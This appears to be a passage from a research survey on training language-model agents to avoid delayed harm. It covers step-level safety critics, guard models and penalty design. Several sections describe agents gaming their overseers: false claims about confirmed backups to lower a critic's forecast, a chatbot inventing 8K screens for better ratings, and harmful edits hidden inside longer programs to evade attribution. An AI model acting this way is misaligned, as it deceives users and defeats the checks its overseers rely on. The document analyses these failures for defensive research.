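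Whether a step is harmful can also depend on what came earlier. The same script call is harmless in most episodes but destructive after the edit, and the current command and its visible context may not show the difference. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, handle this with a recurrent network that keeps a summary of the episode so far. "Non-Markovian" means that safety depends on this history as well as the current state. The network outputs a probability that each step is safe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that the whole episode is safe. The agent also receives the summary, and in their tests an agent without it could not fully satisfy the safety constraint.

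### How TraCeS divides a verdict among the steps

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, developed this into a method that needs to know neither the cost of any step nor how much cost is acceptable. It needs only a verdict on an episode, which is "accept" if no violation has happened and "reject" if one has. They assume that nothing can undo a violation, so the chance of having avoided one can only fall as the episode goes on. Their estimator writes this chance after $T$ steps as a product:

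$$\hat P_T = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T, \qquad 0 \le p_t \le 1.$$

A factor of 1 means the step added no evidence of a violation. A factor of 0.1 means the chance of having stayed safe fell to a tenth of its previous value.

Training adjusts the factors to match the verdicts. With $y = 1$ for an accepted episode and $y = 0$ for a rejected one, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\,y \log \hat P_T - (1-y)\log(1 - \hat P_T).$$

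Training on an accepted episode pushes every factor towards 1. A rejected episode needs a low product, but its verdict doesn't show which factor should be low, so the estimator has to learn this by comparing episodes. For example, a low factor for an ordinary directory listing would raise the loss in every accepted episode that contains the same listing.

The method then converts each step's factor $p_t$ into a cost $c_t = -\log p_t$, so a factor of 1 has zero cost and the costs of an episode add up to $-\log \hat P_T$. To make at least 90% of episodes acceptable, training keeps the average total cost below $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so an agent within this limit also meets the 90% target, provided that the estimator is accurate. In practice the limit is much stricter than the 90% target. The method caps the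 cost of a single step at 7, and if every violation had that cost, the limit would allow violations in only 1.5% of episodes.

Low and colleagues pass these costs to PPO-Lagrangian, a standard training method that uses the multiplier described earlier. PPO-Lagrangian also trains its own cost critic, which predicts how much cost will follow from each state.

#### Results on 12 control tasks

The tasks involve simulated robots that run or circle while staying below a speed or inside a boundary. Each step outside the limit has a hidden cost of 1, and the total should not exceed 25. The researchers used the hidden costs only to produce verdicts and to measure the results:

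| Method | Information used in training | Tasks with an average cost of 25 or less |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | The true cost of every step | 7 of 12 |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | Verdicts and the cost limit | 7 of the 8 it could run |
| Simple model of costs and limit | Verdicts | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Verdicts | 12 of 12 |

TraCeS gave up some reward to stay within the limit, earning less than PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs on 11 of the 12 tasks. It used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per run, but also stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks when the researchers allowed it only 1,000. For those 1,000, they chose the episodes whose estimated cost was least certain. When they chose episodes at random instead, TraCeS went over the limit on two tasks.

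These results come from the main experiments, in which TraCeS received a verdict every 20 steps on eight tasks and every 5 steps on the other four. With only one verdict at the end of each episode and 5,000 labelled episodes, it stayed within the cost limit on two of the four tasks tested. Its average costs on the other two were 26.6 and 50.8.

### Where TraCeS would put the blame for the edit

Intermediate verdicts would move the blame to the damage step. Suppose a program checks the maintenance server every five steps. The records are intact at steps 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so it accepts each time. A low factor for the edit at step 6 would contradict all five verdicts. The first rejection comes at step 35, so the estimator has to assign the low factor to one of steps 31 to 35.

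A single verdict at the end avoids this contradiction, but capping each factor at 1 then makes it harder to blame the edit. In one of every ten episodes with the edit, the agent checks the setting and the records survive, so every factor, including the edit's, must be close to 1 to match the verdict. The other nine episodes have the same kind of history up to step 6, so the estimator must give the edit the same factor in those too. The best fit leaves the edit at 1 and lowers the factor for running the script unchecked. An estimator that couldn't tell checked episodes from unchecked ones would instead give the edit a factor of about 0.10, so in this example, the estimator that can tell them apart places the blame on a later step.

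The robot experiments show a similar tendency. The learned cost peaks near the step at which the hidden total crosses 25, which Low and colleagues present as evidence that the method locates violations. The peak does match the time of the violation, but each step outside the limit adds the same cost of 1, so the step that crosses the threshold adds no more to the total than each of the 25 out-of-limit steps before it. Low and colleagues caution that the scores do not uniquely recover the hidden costs.

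A developer could have the critic predict whether harm will happen by labelling each partial episode with its final result. The cap on each step's factor would still be a problem, because an action can raise the chance of a safe ending. Leaving the setting alone at step 6 raises it from 0.78 to 0.95, and checking at step 34 raises it from 0.10 to 1. TraCeS could give these actions a factor of 1 at best, the same as a directory listing. The method assumes irreversibility, which holds for deleting records but not for putting them at risk. An agent that set the retention period to 0 at step 6 and restored it at step 15 would still be penalised for the edit and would get no credit for the repair.

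Logarithms also distort the forecast. Even without the cap, the edit's factor would be 0.10/0.78, or about 0.13, which gives a penalty of 2.05. The script call would take the chance of a safe ending from 0.10 to 0 and receive the maximum penalty of 7. It would look more than three times as bad as the edit, although it contributed less than a sixth as much to the expected harm. Subtracting the probabilities instead of dividing them would restore the drops of 0.68 for the edit and 0.10 for the script call.

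TraCeS might still discourage the edit indirectly. If the cost critic in PPO-Lagrangian learns that a retention period of 0 leads to a large cost at step 34, training will penalise the action that produced that setting. But the cost critic would then be making the long-range forecast that training on the verdicts did not teach. The 12 robot tasks don't test this much, since they assign the cost as soon as the robot breaks the limit, and GRPO has no cost critic to make that forecast.

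### VANGUARD forecasts, then judges

Language-model critics can read commands, settings and error messages. The clearest attempt to make one forecast delayed harm is VANGUARD, an 8-billion-parameter model. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained it on simulated agent episodes in which another model generated the tool results. They cut each episode at key decision points and had GPT-5.5 label the part before each cut and summarise what happened after it. GPT-5.5 labelled 34,100 of the 75,180 partial episodes safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

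VANGUARD first writes a short forecast of what the agent will do next, then uses the forecast and the partial episode to choose one of the three labels. During training, the model writes eight forecasts for each partial episode and makes eight judgements from each forecast. The reward for a judgement depends mainly on whether the label is correct. Half of a forecast's reward depends on its similarity to the real continuation, and the other half on how well the judgements based on it scored. A forecast that describes routine commands accurately but omits the deletion would therefore lose some of the reward that depends on the judgements.

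The researchers placed VANGUARD in front of a Qwen3-32B agent and stopped an episode whenever it chose "unsafe". One of their tests, LPS-Bench, measures whether agents that operate a computer notice dangers in long plans. They report the share of episodes that failed the safety check as an attack success rate, though some of the test scenarios involve no attacker:

| Guard | Attack success on LPS-Bench |
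|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Best other guard | 0.323 |
| VANGUARD | 0.075 |
| VANGUARD trained without the forecasting task | 0.211 |
| VANGUARD trained to forecast, but judging without a forecast | 0.163 |
| VANGUARD given a summary of the real continuation | 0.053 |

Training without forecasting cuts VANGUARD's lead over the best other guard from 0.248 to 0.112, so forecasting accounts for a little more than half of that lead. The rest probably comes from the training data and the judging task. Training forecasting and judging separately gave a score of 0.484, worse than leaving forecasting out. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often VANGUARD stopped harmless work on LPS-Bench. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents may read hidden malicious instructions, the agent completed as many harmless tasks with VANGUARD as without a guard.

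The tests on early parts of an episode matter more for delayed harm. When VANGUARD could read only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench episode, attack success was 0.498. Qwen3Guard, a guard that does not forecast, did better at 0.332. Attack success with VANGUARD fell to 0.279 when it could read half the episode and 0.151 when it could read three-quarters. The edit comes at step 6 of 40, which is within the first quarter. Some of the early misses may be unavoidable because the dangerous decision may come later in the episode. The published results do not separate those cases from warning signs that VANGUARD missed.

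VANGUARD's labels also mix forecasting harm with detecting it, because its instructions apply "unsafe" both to episodes that will lead to harm and to those that already contain a harmful action. A critic could score well on the second group without forecasting anything. A retention period of 0 might also be labelled "potentially unsafe", which does not stop the agent.

VANGUARD also reads at most 6,000 characters of the episode so far. At 200 tokens per step, the maintenance agent would write more than that within about ten steps, even without tool results. If the guard keeps the most recent text, its input will no longer include the edit by step 34. If it keeps the earliest text, its input will never include the script call.

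*SafeMCP* (2026) trains a guard model to predict the next state after an action and to list unsafe actions and states that may come later. On the maintenance server, predicting the next state alone would not be enough, because the state right after the edit differs in only one setting.

### Judging one tool call at a time

Other guards assess a proposed action directly. StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, reads the history and one proposed tool call and decides whether the call is safe to execute. Its training data has an unusual design:

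1. A program generates an episode in which one chosen step is the first unsafe decision.
2. It keeps everything before that step and generates two safe versions of the rest. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it notices the risk and continues by a safe route.
3. It adds a harmless episode that uses the same tools, so that the guard does not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

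For the maintenance job, the matched episodes would share steps 1 to 5 and differ from step 6 onward. A guard trained on them could not use the earlier directory listings to tell the safe version from the unsafe one. Matching controls for history much as replay does, but the generator labels the unsafe action in advance and never measures how often harm follows it.

Across AgentDojo and a similar test, AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. The guard was 95.7% accurate on one set of single tool calls, but Zheng and colleagues list longer workflows among the settings they have not covered. At the same error rate, a 40-step episode with one edit to find would contain about 1.7 wrong verdicts on average. Such errors can erode much of the gain from step-level credit.

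*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard called TS-Guard. For each proposed call, the guard judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack hidden in a tool result, and whether the call is safe. The guard's explanation then goes back to the agent, which can choose a different action. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks from 56.2% to 1.2% and raised the completion of user tasks from 26.9% to 42.8%. When the same guard ended the episode instead, successful attacks fell to about 1%, but the agent completed only 20.8% of user tasks.

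On another test of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received the full explanation and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating. The maintenance edit would give TS-Guard less to explain, because the user's request is legitimate and there is no attacker. The guard would have to recognise the danger from only the number 0 and perhaps a description of the tool.

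#### Blocking an action and training an agent

Developers have used these critics for different purposes:

| Critic | What it scores | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | Whether a violation has happened by each step | Training simulated robots |
| VANGUARD | Whether an episode will lead to harm or already contains it | Stopping a language-model agent |
| StepGuard | One proposed tool call | Blocking a language-model agent's actions |
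| TS-Guard | One proposed tool call | Warning a language-model agent before it acts |

A guard can prevent harm by blocking just one necessary step. If it never flagged the edit but always stopped the script call at step 34, it would save the records every time and score perfectly on a test of prevented harm. Training on the same verdicts would penalise only the script call. Even if the guard correctly labelled both actions "unsafe", its labels would penalise them equally, whereas training also needs the relative size of each contribution. The low attack rates of VANGUARD, StepGuard and TS-Guard are therefore weak evidence that these models can identify causal steps.

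Some researchers use language-model critics in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses one to find the passage in a model's output that breaks a safety rule, and turns the verdict into a reward. The critic was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples, but it only had to find violations already present in the text. Agarwal and colleagues use language-model judges to train tool-using agents, but those judges compare complete episodes. Neither method trains an agent on a forecast of harm many steps ahead.

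### Correlation mistaken for cause

A critic can forecast harm accurately and still attribute it to the wrong step. Suppose half of its training episodes come from a careful model that always lists directories in long form and never makes the edit. The other half come from a careless model that uses the short form and makes the edit 40% of the time. The careful model loses the records in 5% of episodes and the careless one in 39%, so the overall harm rate is still 22%.

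When the critic reads a short directory listing at step 2, it correctly raises its forecast of harm from 22% to 39%. If the careless model then makes the edit, the forecast rises from 39% to 90%. These changes give the listing a score of −0.17 and the edit a score of −0.51. Replay would show that changing the form of the listing has no effect, but training on these scores would teach an agent to write longer directory listings.

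The problem in this example is that the critic's input doesn't identify the model that is acting, so the listing becomes a clue to which model it is. If the critic's training episodes all came from the agent being trained, and its input included the full state, an exact forecast would give the listing a score of zero. Real critics seldom meet these conditions. For instance, VANGUARD's training episodes come from an uncensored 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, and other guards combine episodes from several models.

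TraCeS's design has the same weakness because it assigns low factors to steps that occur disproportionately in rejected episodes. StepGuard's matched episodes are the most direct remedy, since the two versions of each episode share the same history. If a critic was trained on ordinary episodes, replaying the steps to which it assigns the most blame would expose the error.

### What happens as the agent changes

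Like a replay score, a "will happen" forecast goes out of date when the agent changes. Suppose the critic learned from an agent that always checked the retention setting before running the script. None of the episodes with the edit ended in harm, while 5% of those without it did, for the unrelated reasons assumed earlier. The overall harm rate was 4%, so the critic would give the edit a score of +0.04. If later training taught the agent to skip the check to save time, the edit would become very dangerous, but the critic would still give it a small positive score.

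"Has happened" labels stay valid when the agent changes, because a missing database is still missing whatever the current agent would do. Low and colleagues can keep old labelled episodes and mix them with new ones whenever they retrain the estimator, which also stops it from forgetting earlier kinds of violation. Retraining and running the estimator added only about 4% to the training time on the two tasks they timed. Old final results are less useful to a forecasting critic because they reflect how an earlier version of the agent would have finished. The critic needs recent episodes, or new continuations from old states.

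The agent may also start doing things the critic has never seen, such as switching off the nightly backups. Chirra and colleagues ask for new labels only when an episode contains enough unfamiliar states, so the requests become rarer as training stabilises. They recognise familiar states by converting each one to a short code that similar states share. For an agent that writes free text, the code would have to ignore differences in wording but reflect a change from 30 to 0. If both settings produced the same code, the method would never request a label for the edit.

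### When the agent learns to satisfy the critic

Using a critic for training also pushes the agent towards whatever the critic scores well. Suppose that after the edit, the agent writes that it has confirmed a backup exists, although it has not looked. If this lowers the critic's forecast of harm from 90% to 20%, the step's score rises from −0.68 to +0.02. Training would then encourage the false statement along with the edit, even though the agent did not intend to deceive.

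The developer can limit the damage by using the final check as the last forecast. The forecast then jumps from 20% to 100% when the records disappear at step 34, so the script call gets −0.80. The total blame is still 0.78, but nearly all of it has moved from the edit to the action the user requested. If training used only the critic's forecasts and ignored the final result, the agent could avoid the penalty completely.

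One defence is to hide the agent's explanations from the critic, so that a false claim about backups would have no effect on it. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which predicts when an agent will cross a safety line, models only the safety implications of the agent's observable actions. The agent could still learn to make the same change in a less recognisable way, for example by running a program that edits the setting.

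The tests of VANGUARD, StepGuard and TS-Guard cannot show how serious this problem is, because none of them trained the agent to score well with the guard. Mou and colleagues trained the agent and guard separately and propose joint training as future work, which would make the problem more pressing. A developer who trains an agent against a critic can at least compare the critic's forecasts with later results. Of the episodes given a 20% risk after step 6, about 20% should lose the records, and a much higher share would suggest that the agent has found a weakness in the critic. Agreement would not be enough to show that the critic works, since one that always predicted 22% would pass the same test without ever attributing the risk to the edit.

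## How should the attributed penalty enter training, and what can go wrong?

Suppose a replay, a judge or a critic has identified step 6 as the cause of the lost records. The developer still has to use that finding to change the agent's policy without degrading what it has learned about doing its job. One way is to apply the task reward to the whole episode and the safety penalty only to the step identified as the cause.

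### An update with two channels

For step $t$ of episode $i$, the score in the policy gradient becomes

$$\Psi_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{task}} - \lambda\, H_i\, w_{i,t}.$$

$A_i^{\text{task}}$ is the GRPO advantage computed from the task reward alone. $H_i$ is 1 if the episode ended in harm and 0 otherwise. $w_{i,t}$ is the step's share of the blame, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of safety. If attribution assigns blame only to step 6, the other 39 steps keep their task advantage and receive no penalty.

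Suppose six of eight maintenance episodes finish the job, and two of those six lose the records. Each of the six has a task advantage of +0.58, so the edit has a total advantage of $0.58 - \lambda$ in the two harmful ones. If $\lambda$ is below 0.58, the update would still encourage the edit in those episodes. Over many episodes, the task term for the edit averages to zero unless the edit helps the agent finish the job.

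Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that adding the task and safety rewards before normalising them can erase the difference between very different episodes. Suppose two episodes finish the job and lose the records, while a third does neither. If finishing the job earns +1 and losing the records earns −1, all three episodes total zero and GRPO gets no learning signal from them. Normalising the rewards separately gives task scores of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and safety scores of −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. Liu and colleagues present an equivalent case as one where their method preserves the difference, but with equal weights these scores still cancel if both apply to the whole episode. They no longer cancel once the safety score applies only to step 6.

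The safety channel also needs a different kind of normalisation, because nearly all its scores are zero. A group of eight episodes has 320 steps, and perhaps two of them carry a penalty of 1. Standardising over all 320 would turn each −1 into −12.6 and give every other step a small bonus. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents on blame assigned to single actions. It instead caps the total penalty per episode at 0.5 and does not rescale it.

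They also average the penalty over the tokens of the blamed action, but the task score over the whole episode. With 40 steps of equal length, a penalty of 0.5 on the edit has the same effect as a score of −20 under the episode-wide average. If a developer instead added −0.5 to the edit's task score of +0.58, the total would be +0.08, and training would still encourage the edit.

### Penalties that follow the action at once

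The closest tested case is *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026). It is motivated by agents that make phone calls for people. Breaking a rule, such as calling outside business hours, may help these agents settle a dispute, and a reward for the result alone would not discourage that. *RLVP* therefore adds a rule engine, a program that checks each action against the state just before it. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty on its own tokens, and an action that meets a requirement gets a credit. *RLVP* keeps the reward for solving the task in a separate channel and normalises it separately.

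They tested this on TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands in isolated containers. The rules flag destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B were:

| | Task reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

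The difference in success is smaller than the variation between runs. The agent also did more useful work, so it did not reduce violations by becoming passive. But it rarely solved a task under either method, so it is unclear how much the penalties would reduce a capable agent's performance. The violation count would also omit any harmful action that no rule describes. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters kept a high success rate and broke the rules in almost no episodes.

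Unlike a penalty at the end of an episode, a rule against the retention edit would penalise all 20 edits in 100 episodes, including the two after which the records survived.

### The inaction trap

A penalty used alone can teach the agent to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. Suppose refusing the maintenance job avoids all harm. An agent that does the job and never makes the edit still loses the records 5% of the time, so its average score is −0.05. Refusing scores 0, so training favors it. If finishing the job earns a reward of 1, the careful agent averages 0.95, while refusing still scores 0.

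Li and Shi saw this happen when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with only a penalty for invalid proof steps. Success fell to about zero in all three runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run out of three. They draw four design rules from their experiments, which apply to the maintenance agent as follows:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can recognise, such as setting the retention period to 0. A penalty for making no progress would reward the agent for stopping early.
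2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
3. Give credit for the safe alternative, such as listing the records that a change would expose.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the safe alternative, and that it can't earn the credit by imitation. In one test the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing. It never tried this, so no reward could reinforce it until the researchers added a demonstration.

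An attributed penalty satisfies the first of these if the attribution is right. It supplies a safe alternative only if the method also proposes a replacement action, as Canale and Soulis's judges do.

### Turning an attribution into a rule

The rules in these experiments would miss the retention edit. The command changes one number in a configuration file and destroys nothing, and if the agent reads the file first, it also satisfies a general rule to read before writing. To write a rule that caught the edit, someone would have had to foresee that this setting was dangerous. Li and Shi list their hand-written rules among the limitations. In one set of file-handling tasks, three general rules, based on whether a tool observes, changes or verifies something, worked almost as well as specific ones, but the retention edit would count as an ordinary change under them.

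Developers could use attribution to write the missing rule after the first few harmful episodes. A judge proposes step 6 as the cause, a replay confirms that leaving the setting alone saves the records, and the developer writes a rule against shortening the retention period without first listing the affected records. The rule engine can then penalise the edit immediately in later episodes, potentially thousands of them, without further replays.

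A language model might also write the rule. In the grid-world experiments described earlier, Gallego added false warnings to half of all harmless steps, and the model's final safety score fell by only 15% on average, though it fell by 59% in the environment with the subtlest danger. The model learned to distrust warnings that did not recur, and one of its rules counted an action as dangerous only after warnings in at least two episodes. However, all the true warnings came immediately. With delayed harm, a mistaken attribution could recur in the same place every time and pass such a filter.

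A rule can also be too narrow or too broad. Forbidding a value of 0 days would still allow 1 day, which might lose the records just as often. Penalising all configuration changes would push the agent back towards inaction.

### What a wrong attribution costs

Until a rule exists, training depends on the attribution being right in each harmful episode. Suppose a method divides a penalty of 1 among the 40 steps. The average share of each step, over harmful episodes that contain the edit, depends on how the method errs:

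| Method | Edit (step 6) | Script call (step 34) | Each other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Right half the time, errors random | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Right half the time, errors all on step 34 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In proportion to the exact advantages | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0 |

Random errors are not very damaging. The edit receives 39 times as much penalty as any other step, and a method that was right only one time in ten would still give it more than four times as much. The misplaced penalties also fall equally often on the long and short forms of a directory listing, so they mostly cancel.

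Errors do not cancel if they all fall on step 34, the script call. At 50% accuracy, that step then receives as much of the penalty as the edit, and almost four times its proper share. A method with 50% accuracy can therefore be useful or can teach the agent to refuse the user's request, depending on where its errors fall. Judges and critics often favour conspicuous late steps, so a developer needs to know which steps they wrongly blame before training on their answers.

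An experiment by Li and Shi suggests that even a few errors can matter. They replaced the rule engine with the agent's own judgement of its actions, which caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were false. Violations averaged 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under exact rules, and task success was zero. Li and Shi blame the false alarms. However, the model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and success with exact rules was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one successful run and two failures would produce.

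Adding a small penalty to every step can hedge against attribution errors. *TRACER* (2026), which trains a model to decide how much of each tool's output to keep, spreads part of its penalty equally over the active tools and then adjusts each tool's score with a learned prediction. If the prediction fails, the equal part still provides a coarse signal. For the maintenance agent, the edit would always receive some penalty, even if the attribution method never identified it, but this would not correct a bias towards step 34.

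### When the later step deserves a penalty

Penalising step 34 is useful when the agent could have prevented the harm there. If training raised the chance of a check after the edit from 10% to 90%, the harm rate would fall from 22% to

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.06,$$

which is almost as low as the 5% that would remain if the agent never made the edit. A check would also help when a user or another agent has set the period to 0, since the current agent then has no step 6 to learn from. But it gives no protection if a scheduled job deletes the records before the agent looks.

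Training should penalize running the script without checking the setting, and reward checking first. Penalizing every script call would also discourage the agent from running the script after confirming that the setting was safe.

Diao and colleagues give a more precise test for when to blame a later step. They call an action a missed correction if something is already wrong, the agent can see evidence of it, and the agent has a permitted way to respond but doesn't take it. If the evidence is not yet visible, the action only inherits an earlier error and receives no penalty of its own. Step 34 would be a missed correction if the agent's history still showed the edit and the script's description said what the script deletes. If an earlier tool result had dropped out of the history, or the description didn't say this, the script call would only inherit the error.

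To apply the test, a judge model reads the whole episode and proposes candidates. It then judges up to eight actions again, seeing only what the agent could see at the time. When several actions contribute to the same consequence, the method divides the blame for it equally, because one episode cannot show how much each contributed. The method also ignores any category of judgement whose error rate, estimated from human annotations, might exceed 10%.

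After training this way on 92 customer-service tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 40.6% on τ²-Bench, which tests agents that serve retail, airline and telecom customers. That was 9.5 percentage points more than with the final reward alone. Simply penalising the first error in each episode achieved about 70% of that gain. Removing each of four components in turn showed that the second judgement, which is made with later events hidden, mattered most.

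### Has anyone trained an agent on attributed harm?

Diao and colleagues measured task success, and their errors were mistakes such as ordering the wrong item. No published experiment appears to have assigned penalties for delayed harm to the steps that caused it, trained a language-model agent on them, and then measured whether delayed harm became rarer. The nearest experiments each lack part of this:

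| Experiment | What the penalty or label covers | What it trains | Main result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shi | The action that breaks a written rule | The agent | Rule violations |
| Diao and colleagues | Actions that a judge holds responsible | The agent | Task success |
| Loye and colleagues | The whole episode | The agent | Safety and helpfulness |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The whole episode, compared in pairs | The agent | Harmful actions and refusals |
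| Xiong and colleagues | Partial episodes that may lead to harm | A separate guard | Attacks that succeed despite the guard |

Recent safety training still shares credit across the episode. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains computer-use agents on capability and safety together and spreads each episode's credit over its steps so that long episodes do not count more than short ones. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes delayed harm as difficult to attribute and lists adding safety constraints to credit assignment as an open problem for agents that divide a task into subtasks.

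Existing results support the parts of the method separately. Penalties on single actions can reduce the violations they target, and assigning responsibility can improve ordinary task performance. It is unknown whether the two work together when the harm appears 28 steps later and the attribution is sometimes wrong.

### Harm after the episode ends

All of this assumes that the final check detects the damage. Suppose the clean-up script runs from a nightly schedule instead of at step 34. At step 40 the records are still there, so the check detects no harm and there is no penalty to attribute. If the edit also freed some disk space, training would encourage the edit.

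The simplest remedy is to run the check later. In a sandbox, the developer can move the clock forward past the next scheduled jobs and then count the records. On live systems, waiting delays training and gives other causes time to affect the result. If unrelated faults destroyed the records on 1% of servers each day, those faults alone would have destroyed the records on 26% of servers after 30 days. The best time to check is soon after the last process that the agent's changes could affect, but the developer may not know which process that is.

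An early check can also teach the agent to look good when it is checked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with another language model playing the customer. When the customer rated the advice immediately, ratings rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both ratings and real value rose.

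The chatbot could influence the immediate rating by changing what the customer expected, whereas the simulated outcome depended on the product. A maintenance check based on the agent's closing report has the same weakness as the immediate rating. Counting records after the nightly job avoids it. But a simulator that left out the nightly job would miss the harm, even if it were otherwise accurate.

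Another approach is to penalise the loss of options before any damage appears. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes earlier methods that penalise an agent for making states unreachable or learn which actions are hard to reverse. A naive version would also miss the edit, because anyone can change the setting back until the job runs. To catch it, the penalty would have to be based on a prediction of what will happen if nobody intervenes.

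Some harms are caused by an action in an earlier episode. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which an instruction in the agent's persistent memory, which carries over between tasks, is the main cause of a later disclosure, and the tool calls in between only carry it out. If the agent wrote that instruction a week earlier, the harmful episode doesn't contain the action to penalize. The developer would have to record which episode each memory entry came from and apply the penalty to that episode. By then, training may have changed the agent so much that the old episode no longer reflects how it behaves.

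### Actions whose harm is hard to trace

Penalising only the named step also gives the agent a way to avoid the penalty without causing less harm. Suppose that freeing disk space earns 0.2, that $\lambda$ is 1, and that the records disappear in 90% of episodes with the edit. The attribution method names a plain edit in half of those harmful episodes, but names the same edit only 10% of the time when the agent makes it inside a longer program. Ignoring harm from other causes, the average scores are:

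| How the agent makes the edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain command | 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| Inside a longer program | 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.11 |

Training would discourage the first and encourage the second, although they are equally harmful. For this to happen, the agent only has to try both forms occasionally. In this example, any form of the edit that the method identifies as the cause in fewer than 22% of harmful episodes would have a positive score.

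A penalty on the whole episode closes this loophole because it applies to the edit whether or not anyone can trace the harm. But the penalty on each step must not shrink as the number of steps grows. Dividing a penalty of 1 equally, at 0.025 per step, would lower the hidden edit's score only from +0.11 to +0.09, while applying the full penalty to every step would lower it to −0.79. Liu and colleagues describe a related method that gives a reward that is easier to earn only if a more important condition holds. Here, the developer could withhold the whole job reward whenever the records are gone. Both options bring back some of the noise that attribution was meant to remove, and neither helps if the final check misses the harm.

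Credit for repairs creates a different loophole. If the credit for checking the setting after the edit exceeded the penalty for the edit, the agent could gain reward by creating the danger and then removing it. Diao and colleagues limit the credit for repairing the agent's own error to half the penalty for making it. They also show that this limit may not prevent the original error, because an update that makes repairs more likely can make that error more likely too.

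A developer can look for such escapes by keeping one later check out of training and using it only for measurement. If the plain edit becomes rare but this check finds records missing as often as before, the agent has probably switched to an action that the attribution method doesn't detect.
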